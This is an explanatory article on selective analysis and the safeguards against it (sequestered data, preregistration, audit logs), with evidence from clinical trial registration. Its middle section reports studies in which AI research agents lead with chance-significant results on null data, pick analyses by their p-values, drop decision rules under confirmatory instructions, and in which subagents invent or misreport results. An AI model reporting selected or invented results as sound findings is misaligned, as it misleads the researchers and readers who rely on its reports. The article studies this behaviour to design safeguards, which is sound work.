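# Sequestered test data, preregistration and audit trails as safeguards for AI-run studies

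## Selective analysis and the three safeguards against it

Selective analysis means trying several analyses of the same data, or letting the data suggest one, and then reporting the result as though that analysis had been planned from the start. Statisticians have worried about it since at least the 1950s. Almost any dataset allows many reasonable analyses, and some of them will show a striking pattern by chance. Researchers use three main safeguards against this. With sequestered test data, they keep some of the data hidden from everyone who develops the analysis and use those data only to check the finished analysis. With preregistration, they file a dated, unalterable record of their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. With an audit trail, or analysis log, they work on a system that keeps an uneditable record of every analysis they run, reported or not.

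Clinical trials, psychology, economics, particle physics, genetics and health-data platforms have each adopted some version of these safeguards for human analysts. A newer question is whether the same measures would work on AI research agents, which are language-model systems that plan analyses, run them with their own code and report the result. Such an agent can run many analyses in minutes. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff run product tests. It reports that each additional comparison now takes minimal resources, and that in some sessions the agent recommended tricks such as removing the readings from unfavourable days.

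### The p-value and the 5% threshold

Suppose a researcher gives a memory drug to fifty people and a placebo to fifty others, and the drug group scores four points higher on average. Some gap would appear even if the drug did nothing, since no two groups of people are alike. The p-value measures how unusual a gap this large would be if the drug did nothing. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a summary of the data at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually contains a null hypothesis, an assumption of no effect. A small p-value means the data fit the model poorly.

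By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less, though nothing in the mathematics singles out that number. George Cobb, a statistics professor whose remarks helped prompt the Association's statement, observed that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and that they use it because colleges taught it to them. People also misread a p-value of 0.04 as a 4% chance that the drug is useless. It can't mean that, because the calculation starts by assuming that the drug is useless.

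The threshold does put a limit on one kind of mistake. A significant result where no effect exists is a false positive. If the null hypothesis is true and the researcher chose the test before seeing the data, then over many repetitions of the study p falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, write this guarantee as

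Pr(p_q(D) ≤ α) ≤ α,

where D is the data, α is the threshold, and q is the analysis, which includes the choice of people, outcome and null hypothesis. In this expression q is a constant. If the analyst picks q after looking at D, the quantity that matters becomes Pr(p_q(D) ≤ α | Q = q), the chance of a significant result given that the analyst settled on q, and nothing keeps that below α. Take an economist who studies the effect of a minimum wage on employment and reports the figure for teenagers only when it is significant. Every time teenagers appear in her reports the result is significant, whether or not the minimum wage does anything to their employment.

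### Many tests, one report

The crudest way to get a selected result is to run many tests and keep the best one. At the 5% significance level, a test of a true null hypothesis has a 95% chance of being non-significant. If k such tests are independent, the chance that all of them are non-significant is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. That chance is 23% for five tests, passes 50% at 14 and reaches 64% at 20. Statisticians call this rise multiplicity.

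P-hacking is trying or adjusting analyses until one is significant and then reporting that one. It can seem innocent to the researcher doing it. *Encourage Playing with Data and Discourage Questionable Reporting Practices* reproduces examples from Leslie John and colleagues' survey of over 2,000 psychologists, including deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how that changes the result, and stopping data collection early because the hoped-for result has appeared.

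To measure how selective analysis produces false positives, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect (null data), so any significant finding was false. They then counted how often at least one of a small set of analyses reached p < 0.05.

| Liberty the analyst takes | Samples with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
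| Test at 20 people per group, add 10 more per group if nothing shows, test again | 7.7% |
| Control for gender or look for an interaction with it, or do neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then drop one or keep all | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the four liberties were independent risks, together they would produce a false positive in about 36% of samples. The simulated figure is much higher because the analyst can combine the choices, testing every outcome with every subset of conditions, with and without gender, before and after adding participants. But tests on the same data overlap, and the more strongly two outcomes are correlated, the less a second test adds to the error rate. The formula 1 − 0.95^k therefore overstates the false-positive rate for most real sets of k analyses.

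The same authors also p-hacked a real experiment. They reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth than those who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040), a difference that a song cannot cause. The full account, which they printed beside the short one, adds 14 more students and a third song that the short version omits. They checked the results after roughly every ten participants and collected many other variables, including political orientation and participants' answers for the square root of 100. Controlling for one of these variables, the age of the participant's father, made the result significant; without that control, p was 0.33.

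Real studies offer far more analysis options than the simulation did. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, took a single brain-imaging experiment, listed ten processing steps with two to four options each in the literature, and counted 6,912 ways to analyse it. Data cleaning also involves such choices, though it may not look like analysis. Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020), in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, found that combining different ways of cleaning reaction-time data can by itself raise the false-positive rate to 17%.

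### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs only one test can be analysing selectively. They distinguish fishing, where someone runs J tests and reports the best, from a less obvious process in which someone runs a single test that she would not have run had the data looked different. In their notation, y is the data and φ is all the choices that define a test (exclusions, coding, control variables, which comparison to make). A researcher who fixes the test in advance computes T(y; φ). On a forking path, her choices depend on the data, so she computes T(y; φ(y)).

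Their illustration is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a short maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. The researcher expects Democrats to do better with health care and Republicans with the military. Suppose the pattern appears among men but not among women. That fits her theory, since men might be more ideological, so she tests it among men. If it had appeared only among women, that would also have fitted, since women might be more sensitive to context. She runs only one test, but a p-value depends on what would happen across all the datasets that might have turned up, and across those she had many ways to find support for her theory.

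Two papers published in the same psychology journal in the same year compared women at peak fertility with women at other points of the menstrual cycle, but they divided the cycle differently. One took days 6 to 14 as the fertile window and compared them with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both reported significant results, and neither team had preregistered its rules. Gelman and Loken argue, without accusing either team of cheating, that either rule would have seemed the obvious choice to researchers whose data suited it.

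*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes this, arguing that the error rate rises only if the researcher draws a conclusion about the joint null hypothesis, which a significant result on any of the paths would reject. On this view, if she claims only what her one test shows, the rate stays at 5%. The argument holds when the claim is as narrow as the test. In the papers that Gelman and Loken examine, however, the claim was a broad theory that several different results would have supported equally well. Similarly, when a researcher asks an AI agent for "one compelling, defensible finding", as Gunsilius and colleagues did, a result from any path satisfies the request. With this request, four agents reported significant results on null data in 54% to 98% of runs.

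Forking paths are also hard to reconstruct afterwards. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper that maps the points at which analyses branch, describes a study that compared the work of many independent research teams. Identified features of the teams' work explained only 2.6% of the variance in their results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Exploratory analysis searches data for hypotheses, while confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed beforehand. Both are legitimate, but exploratory analysis becomes a problem when it is presented as confirmatory. In-Mind's *A Perfect Storm*, a history of psychology's reform movement, illustrates this with the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes, so that his aim seems remarkable. *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* argues that only analyses that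 researchers specified in advance should be called "confirmatory", and that the common statistical tests are valid only for those.

Gelman and Loken are less strict, because they say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest an exploratory study followed by a confirmatory one. As an example, they describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and significant relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgment, then collected a large new sample before publishing and repeated the study with the procedure and analysis fixed. The repeat had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance if the first estimate was right, but the result was p = 0.59.

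### Two ways to count errors

Someone who openly tests many hypotheses can measure the risk of false positives in two ways. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive, Pr(V ≥ 1), where V is the number of false positives. The false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, is the expected share of false positives among the declared findings. This is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of declared findings and the ratio is set to zero when R is zero.

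If 10 of 100 hypotheses are true and each test detects a true effect 80% of the time, testing at the 5% threshold yields on average 8 correct findings from the real effects and 4.5 false positives from the 90 true nulls. Roughly 36% of the findings are then false, even though each true null had only a 5% chance of producing a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99%.

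Whether to control the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate depends on how much harm a false positive would do. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of choosing one of several new treatments, where a single false positive can make the conclusion wrong. Someone screening chemicals for possible drugs can tolerate a few false leads if they don't overwhelm the next stage. The choice also affects what a study can claim. One trial compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 outcomes in 421 heart-attack patients. Holding the familywise rate to 5% leaves three significant differences, while holding the false discovery rate to 5% adds a fourth, the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095). On null data the two rates are equal, because every finding is false and the share of false findings is therefore either none or all.

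Both calculations require the number of tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that forking paths make the effective number much larger than the number reported.

### What each safeguard restricts

Sequestration limits what the analyst can see. She explores one part of the data for as long as she likes, adapting the analysis to what she finds, and then runs the finished analysis once on the held-back part, which a third party may hold (an arrangement known as data escrow). Since the held-back data had no influence on φ, the analysis is fixed with respect to them, and the p-value computed from them has its ordinary meaning. Sequestration does not solve the problem of repeated use, because each time she acts on a result from the held-back data, her analysis depends on those data a little more.

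Preregistration limits what the analyst can change by fixing φ before y is known. Its more detailed form, the pre-analysis plan, states which tests she will run and how. Preregistration reduces flexibility, and Gunsilius and colleagues point out that flexibility is much of what makes an AI agent useful as an analyst. It also doesn't establish what the analyst already knew when she wrote the plan. Gelman and Loken work largely with public data on elections and opinion that others have studied many times, and they consider preregistration "close to meaningless" for such data.

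A log limits what the report can leave out. Wasserstein and Lazar hold that selective reporting makes p-values "essentially uninterpretable", and they ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed. Simmons and colleagues proposed similar disclosure rules, but concede that these will not stop deliberate deception or reveal whole experiments that nobody wrote up. A log outside the analyst's control does not depend on her honesty, though it can still miss work done elsewhere. An agent's own corrections cannot replace such a log. Some of the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not fix the p-values because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

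A log does not prevent the search or settle how much a reader should discount a result that came from forty attempts. It is weakest against forking paths. The researcher with the maths test glanced at her data, saw a pattern among men and ran one statistical test, so her log contains only that test unless the system also recorded the glance.

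## What AI research agents report when nothing constrains their analysis

Many social scientists already hand part of their data analysis to AI research agents. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey that Lyttelton and colleagues ran in February and March 2026, in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the survey.

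Several groups have since measured what these agents report when researchers let them choose the analysis. In some experiments the agents reported false findings in nearly every run, but in others they dropped attractive claims when their own tests did not support them.

### A trial with nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment-support programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, and at each site a random half received the programme. The simulation recorded nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of them.

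The agent received a codebook that fixed the general method, a regression of an outcome on treatment. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants and the control variables. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 possible tests, before the agent divides the participants by sex, education or anything else. The agent was asked to explore the data, report one finding that would motivate the team's next study, explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The request did not mention statistical significance.

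| Model | Runs that led with p ≤ 0.05 | Median tests the agent said it ran | Openings that gave no reason for doubt | Openings that said the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 35% | 54% |

The last three columns cover only the runs with a significant finding. The last two are based on a language model's reading of the first 800 characters of each report, with the statistics masked.

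The regressions themselves were sound, and the false findings came from the choice among them. On fresh datasets with no effect, Luna's finished programs gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about the rate expected from a valid 5% test.

In the table, the agents that ran more tests reported fewer false findings. With a median of 90 tests or more, all four agents probably had a significant result available most of the time, even though the tests overlap. Opus 5.5 still led with a non-significant result in 45 of its 97 runs. The models seem to have differed mainly in what they did with results that were significant by chance. The agents reported the test counts themselves, and Luna may have counted less carefully, but either way a reader can't infer much from the number of tests alone.

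The rate of false findings also depends on how runs with disclaimers are counted. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often opened by saying that their finding would not survive a correction for multiple tests or was consistent with chance. If those runs don't count as false findings, the rate stays at about 72% for Sol and 97% for Luna but falls to about a quarter of runs for both Claude models, which is still five times the rate expected at the significance threshold. The disclaimers also help only people who read them. The agents never returned a corrected p-value as their headline number, so a program that collected results from many runs would pick up the uncorrected figures.

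Simulated data might invite selection in a way that real data do not, so the study repeated the exercise with Luna on data from three published economics experiments: a workplace wellness programme, a financial-information video for working mothers and a survey on ethical shopping. It shuffled the record of who received the treatment in the first two and added a fictitious treatment to the third. It also renamed the variables and removed anything that identified the original experiments. Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets.

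They then added a real effect to the simulated trial. When the programme raised employment at 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, Luna reported a significant finding in all 99 usable runs, and it did so again when the effect was 9.6 points. It had also reported one in 97 of 99 runs with no effect, so a significant result from Luna was almost no evidence that the programme worked. Luna did usually lead with an outcome that the programme had affected. It led with an unaffected outcome in only 12 of 99 runs with the smaller effect, and in only one run with the larger effect. An agent like this can be good at suggesting where an effect might be, even if its significant results are useless for confirming it.

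### Sound analyses, chosen by their results

A second experiment shows how the selection happens. David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the original data and asked it to compare the change in employment in the two states. This request was more pointed than the one in the simulated trial, because it asked Luna to lead with the most statistically compelling analysis it could justify.

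On the full data, Luna reported that the increase raised employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). The agent was then rerun on about 3,000 random subsets of 150 restaurants to see how often it chose the same analysis. It did so in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the original, and in 7.2% of the others. The two rates would be equal if the data had played no part in the choice. The same reruns also provide a correction for the p-value.

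How the agents measured employment and whether they adjusted for restaurant chain had the most influence on whether the final results were significant. The agents picked a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most significant result as when it did not. They also treated the measure in Luna's original analysis, full-time-equivalent staff without managers, as a kind of default, choosing it 39% of the time even when another measure gave a smaller p-value. The reported p-values still bunched just below 0.05.

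A referee would have had trouble spotting any of this. GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed each final analysis with the estimates and p-values removed, and judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound. Although the judge was a language model, its verdict is plausible because a competent economist might choose any option on the list.

In 97.9% of the runs, the agent ran analyses directly in the command line before it wrote any script to a file, so the saved files would not have helped much in reconstructing its work. An analysis log for agents therefore has to record the commands they run as well as the files they save.

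Readers also cannot rely on the agent's commentary. In another application, Luna examined whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, using survey answers from 46 countries. It ran the same regression for six outcomes and called the extra regressions only a "breadth check", but then led with support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". On subsets of the countries, Luna chose this analysis again in 79 of 500 cases where the result was at least as strong as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was weaker.

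### What changes with the instructions

The effect of immigration on public support for social policy has become a common test of whether instructions can bias an analysis, because there is a human benchmark for it. Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same data and the same hypothesis, that more immigration reduces this support, and the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau linked the estimates to the researchers' own views on immigration.

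Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the same pattern in agents by assigning them pro- or anti-immigration personas. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated that experiment with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got much the same result. In their study, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction. But Luna reported false findings in 97 of 99 runs when asked for a compelling finding, so a model that resists one kind of pressure evidently may not resist another.

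In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of instruction on the same question. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) 20 times each under each instruction. Under the neutral instruction, which only asked the agent to test the hypothesis, Claude Code concluded that the data supported it in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, close to the share of human teams that had done so (8 of 72). Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, far more than the human teams did, but most of its estimates, like most of theirs, were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

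In the second version, the researchers told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed some of their methods, but the average estimate hardly moved, and the number of runs declaring support for the hypothesis changed only slightly, to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and 4 of 20 for Codex. The third version told the agents to favour defensible results that fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared support in 18 of 20 runs, though its estimates changed much less. The average share of estimates that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

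Under confirmatory instructions, Claude Code reached the opposite verdict from similar numbers, mostly by leaving out the rule that connects the numbers to the verdict. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 written plans contained an explicit decision rule, for example that at least four of six outcomes must show a significant negative effect. Under confirmatory instructions, 8 of 20 did. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule declared support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs without one. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code openly loosened a rule in only three runs.

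Unlike in the simulated trial, where the agent chose the number, the failure here was in how it chose to interpret the number. A log of every regression would expose this fairly easily, since a reader could see that about three-quarters of the estimates did not support the conclusion. A preregistered plan that listed the regressions but not the decision rule would not prevent it.

Codex looks much more resistant to confirmatory instructions. Under them, its share of significant negative estimates, the direction the hypothesis predicts, barely moved (23.4% to 24.7%), and its verdicts of support rose only from 3 to 5 of 20. Its share of significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choices at all. That drop is weaker evidence, because positive estimates count against the hypothesis and a selective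 analyst would also report fewer of them.

Instructions can also remove the agent's freedom to choose which result to report. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and a rule for choosing among them. When the rule was to report one named regression whatever its result, Luna did so in all 200 reruns. When the rule let it drop the named regression if the result was disappointing, Luna kept that regression in 198 of 200 subsets where the result was at least as strong as the original, and in 9 of 200 where it was weaker.

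### Negative results in a longer task

The main contrary evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both.

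Before the runs, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. The researchers read the agents' raw model calls and saved code, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusion more compelling. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them as the tests failed. In one project, a rival method given the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim. On five occasions a subagent, a helper launched by the main agent, invented or misreported results. The main agent had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, also ended in a negative finding, and that agent registered its hypotheses along the way.

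This is evidence that agents do not always report selectively, but it supports less than the phrase "no significant reward hacking" suggests. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to capture, but Kirgis and colleagues count only papers that deceive a reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Under that definition, an agent that made its choices after seeing the data but concealed nothing would not be reward hacking. One of the graders, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

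The other grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail and concluded that no such signal could work. That conclusion is also unsupported, but a count of false positives would not include it. Some collaborators thought that settling so early on a negative result was close to reward hacking.

The sample also includes only five runs, two of them pilots. Even if agents reported selectively in 40% of such projects, all five runs would be free of selective reporting about 8% of the time.

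The same runs are a reason to be cautious about safeguards that consist only of instructions. The researchers required at least 48 hours of exploration before the agent could start writing, though a subagent could waive this minimum. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on its approach after five. Both final papers exceeded the page limit. Luna followed a rule every time in a short task with a menu, but it may not do so in a project that lasts for days.

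### Prompt, model and task

Differences between models are the easiest to establish. Gunsilius and colleagues held the data and the request fixed and still got very different rates from different models. Alizadeh and colleagues gave both of their agents the same text, and the confirmatory instructions produced 18 verdicts of support from one and 5 from the other. These are differences between whole systems, because the GPT and Claude models ran inside different programs. They also may not last, since Queen and Zou, whom Gunsilius and colleagues cite, found that most results about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months of publication.

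What an agent reports does not depend only on the model. Sonnet 5.5 led with a false finding in 74 of 100 runs of the simulated trial, but on the minimum-wage data it showed no selection. It repeated its original analysis in 90.2% of the subsets where the result was at least as strong as the original and in 90.4% of the others. In 97.1% of the runs it declined to lead with the most compelling result, and in one of them it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

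It might have recognised a famous dataset, since it named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its runs. But the two rates were still almost equal, at 77.7% and 77.2%, when the data were disguised, so memory of the paper is probably not the explanation. At least two other explanations remain. The minimum-wage request openly asked for the most significant result, which may have made the problem obvious, while the request in the simulated trial was milder. The minimum-wage task was also narrower, with one question about employment, while the simulated trial offered nine outcomes to choose from. The experiments changed both features at once, so they don't show which mattered. Neither feature protects every model, since the GPT models did select results when given the same minimum-wage request.

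The wording of a request also affects whether a null result counts as an answer. Under the neutral instructions on immigration, agents had to judge whether a hypothesis was true, and they mostly answered that the data did not support it. In the simulated trial, they had to report a finding. They could still lead with a non-significant result, as Opus 5.5 did in nearly half its runs, but that meant disappointing the person who asked.

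The machine-learning projects differed from the trial in ways that probably favoured honest reporting. The agents could run new experiments, so lucky results were tested again. Other AI systems also reviewed their work repeatedly, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. None of the experiments varies these conditions separately, so their contribution is a guess. If the guess is right, fresh data helped most, and an agent analysing an existing survey or a completed trial has none to check its findings against unless someone has held some back.

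## Mandatory registration of clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked under compulsory registration for about twenty years, long enough for others to measure its effects. Trials suit preregistration well because researchers write their plan before any patient results exist. Registration is meant to expose two kinds of selection. A company might run several trials of a drug and publish only the favourable ones, which a public list of all trials would reveal. Researchers might also measure a dozen outcomes, find no effect on the one they planned to rely on, and present another in its place. Doing this without disclosing the change is called outcome switching.

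### How registration became compulsory

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that the National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. At first the law covered only trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors went further and announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began on or after 1 July 2005, and older trials had to be registered by 13 September 2005.

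The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsor or lead investigator of a trial to register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must also post the results within a year of last examining a participant for a primary outcome, the main measure used to judge the treatment. The duty applies to negative as well as positive results, as Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains, and it does not depend on whether the product reaches the market. It generally covers trials of products that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest safety trials. A 2016 rule set out the detailed requirements, and sponsors had to comply from April 2017.

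A trial can satisfy US law and still miss the journals' registration deadline by three weeks. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, note that ClinicalTrials.gov serves mainly as a public list of all trials, including unsuccessful ones, rather than as a record of binding plans. Researchers must enter the design, eligibility criteria and primary outcomes, but a complete analysis plan is optional and uncommon. They can edit the entry at any time. The site keeps every version but displays the newest, so a visitor who doesn't open the history may be reading outcomes that the researchers changed after the trial ended.

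For each outcome, the registration form has fields for a title, a description and a time frame. A broad word such as "depression" is not enough for the title. Researchers should name the scale, how they will summarise it (for instance, as the mean change from the start of the trial) and when in each patient's participation they will measure it. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, examined 538 preregistered outcomes and judged only 12.8% of the definitions complete. In one trial of arthritis drugs, for example, the sponsor registered "no radiographic progression" on a spinal X-ray score without stating what score would count as no progression. A researcher who leaves out the cutoff can still choose it after seeing the data.

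Journals enforce their rule by refusing papers. The FDA can send notices of noncompliance and fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, cites a 2020 investigation that found that the agency had never imposed a fine and that, by some estimates, fewer than half of sponsors complied.

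### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence in favour of registration. It covers large drug and supplement trials on cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. One trial in each group found significant harm. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

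In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin argue that if these researchers had been free to name the primary outcome afterwards, the success rate might have been about the same as before 2000. They can't show that the earlier researchers did this, but 7 of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

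The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 55 trials (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin also make a good case against two other explanations. The share of trials that used placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so the drop probably didn't happen because later trials tested drugs against effective treatments instead. A loss of industry influence doesn't fit either, because drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials.

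Better standard care is harder to dismiss, because a new drug has less left to improve if every patient already receives good treatment. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the trend. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Their list also shows that the primary outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery in 16 of the 30 earlier trials, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can often shift such a measurement without preventing any deaths. This change explains little of the drop, though. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

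The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that registration caused the drop. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, some as early as 1991, so many of these researchers must have registered after they started enrolling patients. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes when the results came in, but it can't have shaped their original plans. And because none of the trials before 2000 were registered and all of the later ones were, the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around that year. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal.

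Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 such trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That is about half the rate Kaplan and Irvin found for trials before 2000, but well above the rate they found for later trials.

### Other comparisons of registered trials

Researchers have also compared registered trials with unregistered ones. Such comparisons don't rely on a single date, but they can be skewed because more careful researchers may be more likely to register. The Publication Plan's *Trial registration may be associated with reduced publication bias* (2015) describes a study in which 70% of unregistered trials reported positive results, against 52% of registered ones. Joseph Ross, an editor at the journal that published the study, wrote that this suggested but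 did not prove that registration at least partly reduces selective reporting.

*Association between trial registration and positive study findings* found little evidence that registered and unregistered trials differed overall in how often they reported positive findings. Among trials without industry funding, registered trials were 25% less likely to report a positive finding, while there was essentially no gap among industry-funded trials. This contrast was only just statistically significant and disappeared in further checks.

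Fang, Gordon and Humphreys studied whether publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often, shrank after trial registration was introduced. Decker and Ottaviani report that the study, published in 2015, found no evidence that the journals' requirement had any effect. This does not contradict Kaplan and Irvin, because registration might stop researchers from swapping outcomes within a trial while editors still prefer significant results and authors still leave other results unpublished.

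P-hacking usually leaves a pile-up of results just on the significant side of the 5% threshold. Earlier studies found this pile-up in journal articles in several fields, but *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) found none in the p-values that sponsors post on ClinicalTrials.gov. It did find that the number of results jumped at the threshold, and stayed higher beyond it, in late-stage trials by smaller drug companies. That pattern would appear if some of those companies withheld results that were not significant.

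They also found that 45.7% of companies' primary results were significant in phase II, where sponsors typically test a drug on a small group of patients, and 70.6% in phase III, the trials that weigh most in the decision to approve it. Some rise is expected because companies abandon drugs that do badly in phase II, but a rise beyond that would look suspicious. For the ten largest companies, dropping these drugs explains nearly all of the rise, and the remaining 3.4 percentage points could easily be chance. For smaller companies, some of the rise remains unexplained.

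Sponsors had entered all of these phase III trials in the same registry, though some did so late, and most of the industry results were still positive. Registration may have contributed to the 8% success rate that Kaplan and Irvin found in the heart institute's trials, but it doesn't by itself make success rare.

Decker and Ottaviani later compared drug trials that sponsors had registered before the start with those registered afterwards, using 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 trials. The distribution of p-values jumped at the 5% threshold for late-registered trials but not for preregistered ones. Secondary outcomes, on which less money depends, showed no jump in either group. The difference persisted among trials by the same sponsor, so it does not arise only because honest companies register early.

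This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but nobody randomly assigned the trials to early or late registration. The method also detects only selection that affects p-values near the threshold. If a company replaced a failed outcome with one that had a p-value of 0.001, it would not detect the switch.

Oostrom examines how trial results vary with funding for antidepressants and antipsychotics, where different funders have often tested the same pair of drugs. For example, Wyeth's drug Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

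This sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards. Among preregistered trials it was roughly zero, although the difference from other trials was significant only at the 10% level. Oostrom attributes most of the effect to unfavourable trials going unpublished, and registration makes such trials harder to hide. She cautions that the decline cannot be credited to registration alone, because the 2007 law and changing norms about transparency came in the same period.

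### Outcome switching in published reports

Registration records the primary outcome, but researchers can still report a different one. In 2004, Chan and colleagues studied outcome switching by comparing 274 protocols submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s with the published reports. According to the James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests of treatments, whether an outcome was reported depended partly on whether it was significant, and significant harms were less likely to become public. The trial investigators denied suppressing any data.

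Registries later allowed anyone to compare a trial's registered outcomes with its published ones. BITSS's *Can the existence of a registry help us deal with hidden findings?* describes a 2009 study in which Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 of the trials were adequately registered. In 46 of those (31%), the primary outcome in the paper differed from the registered one, and the differences mostly favoured significant results.

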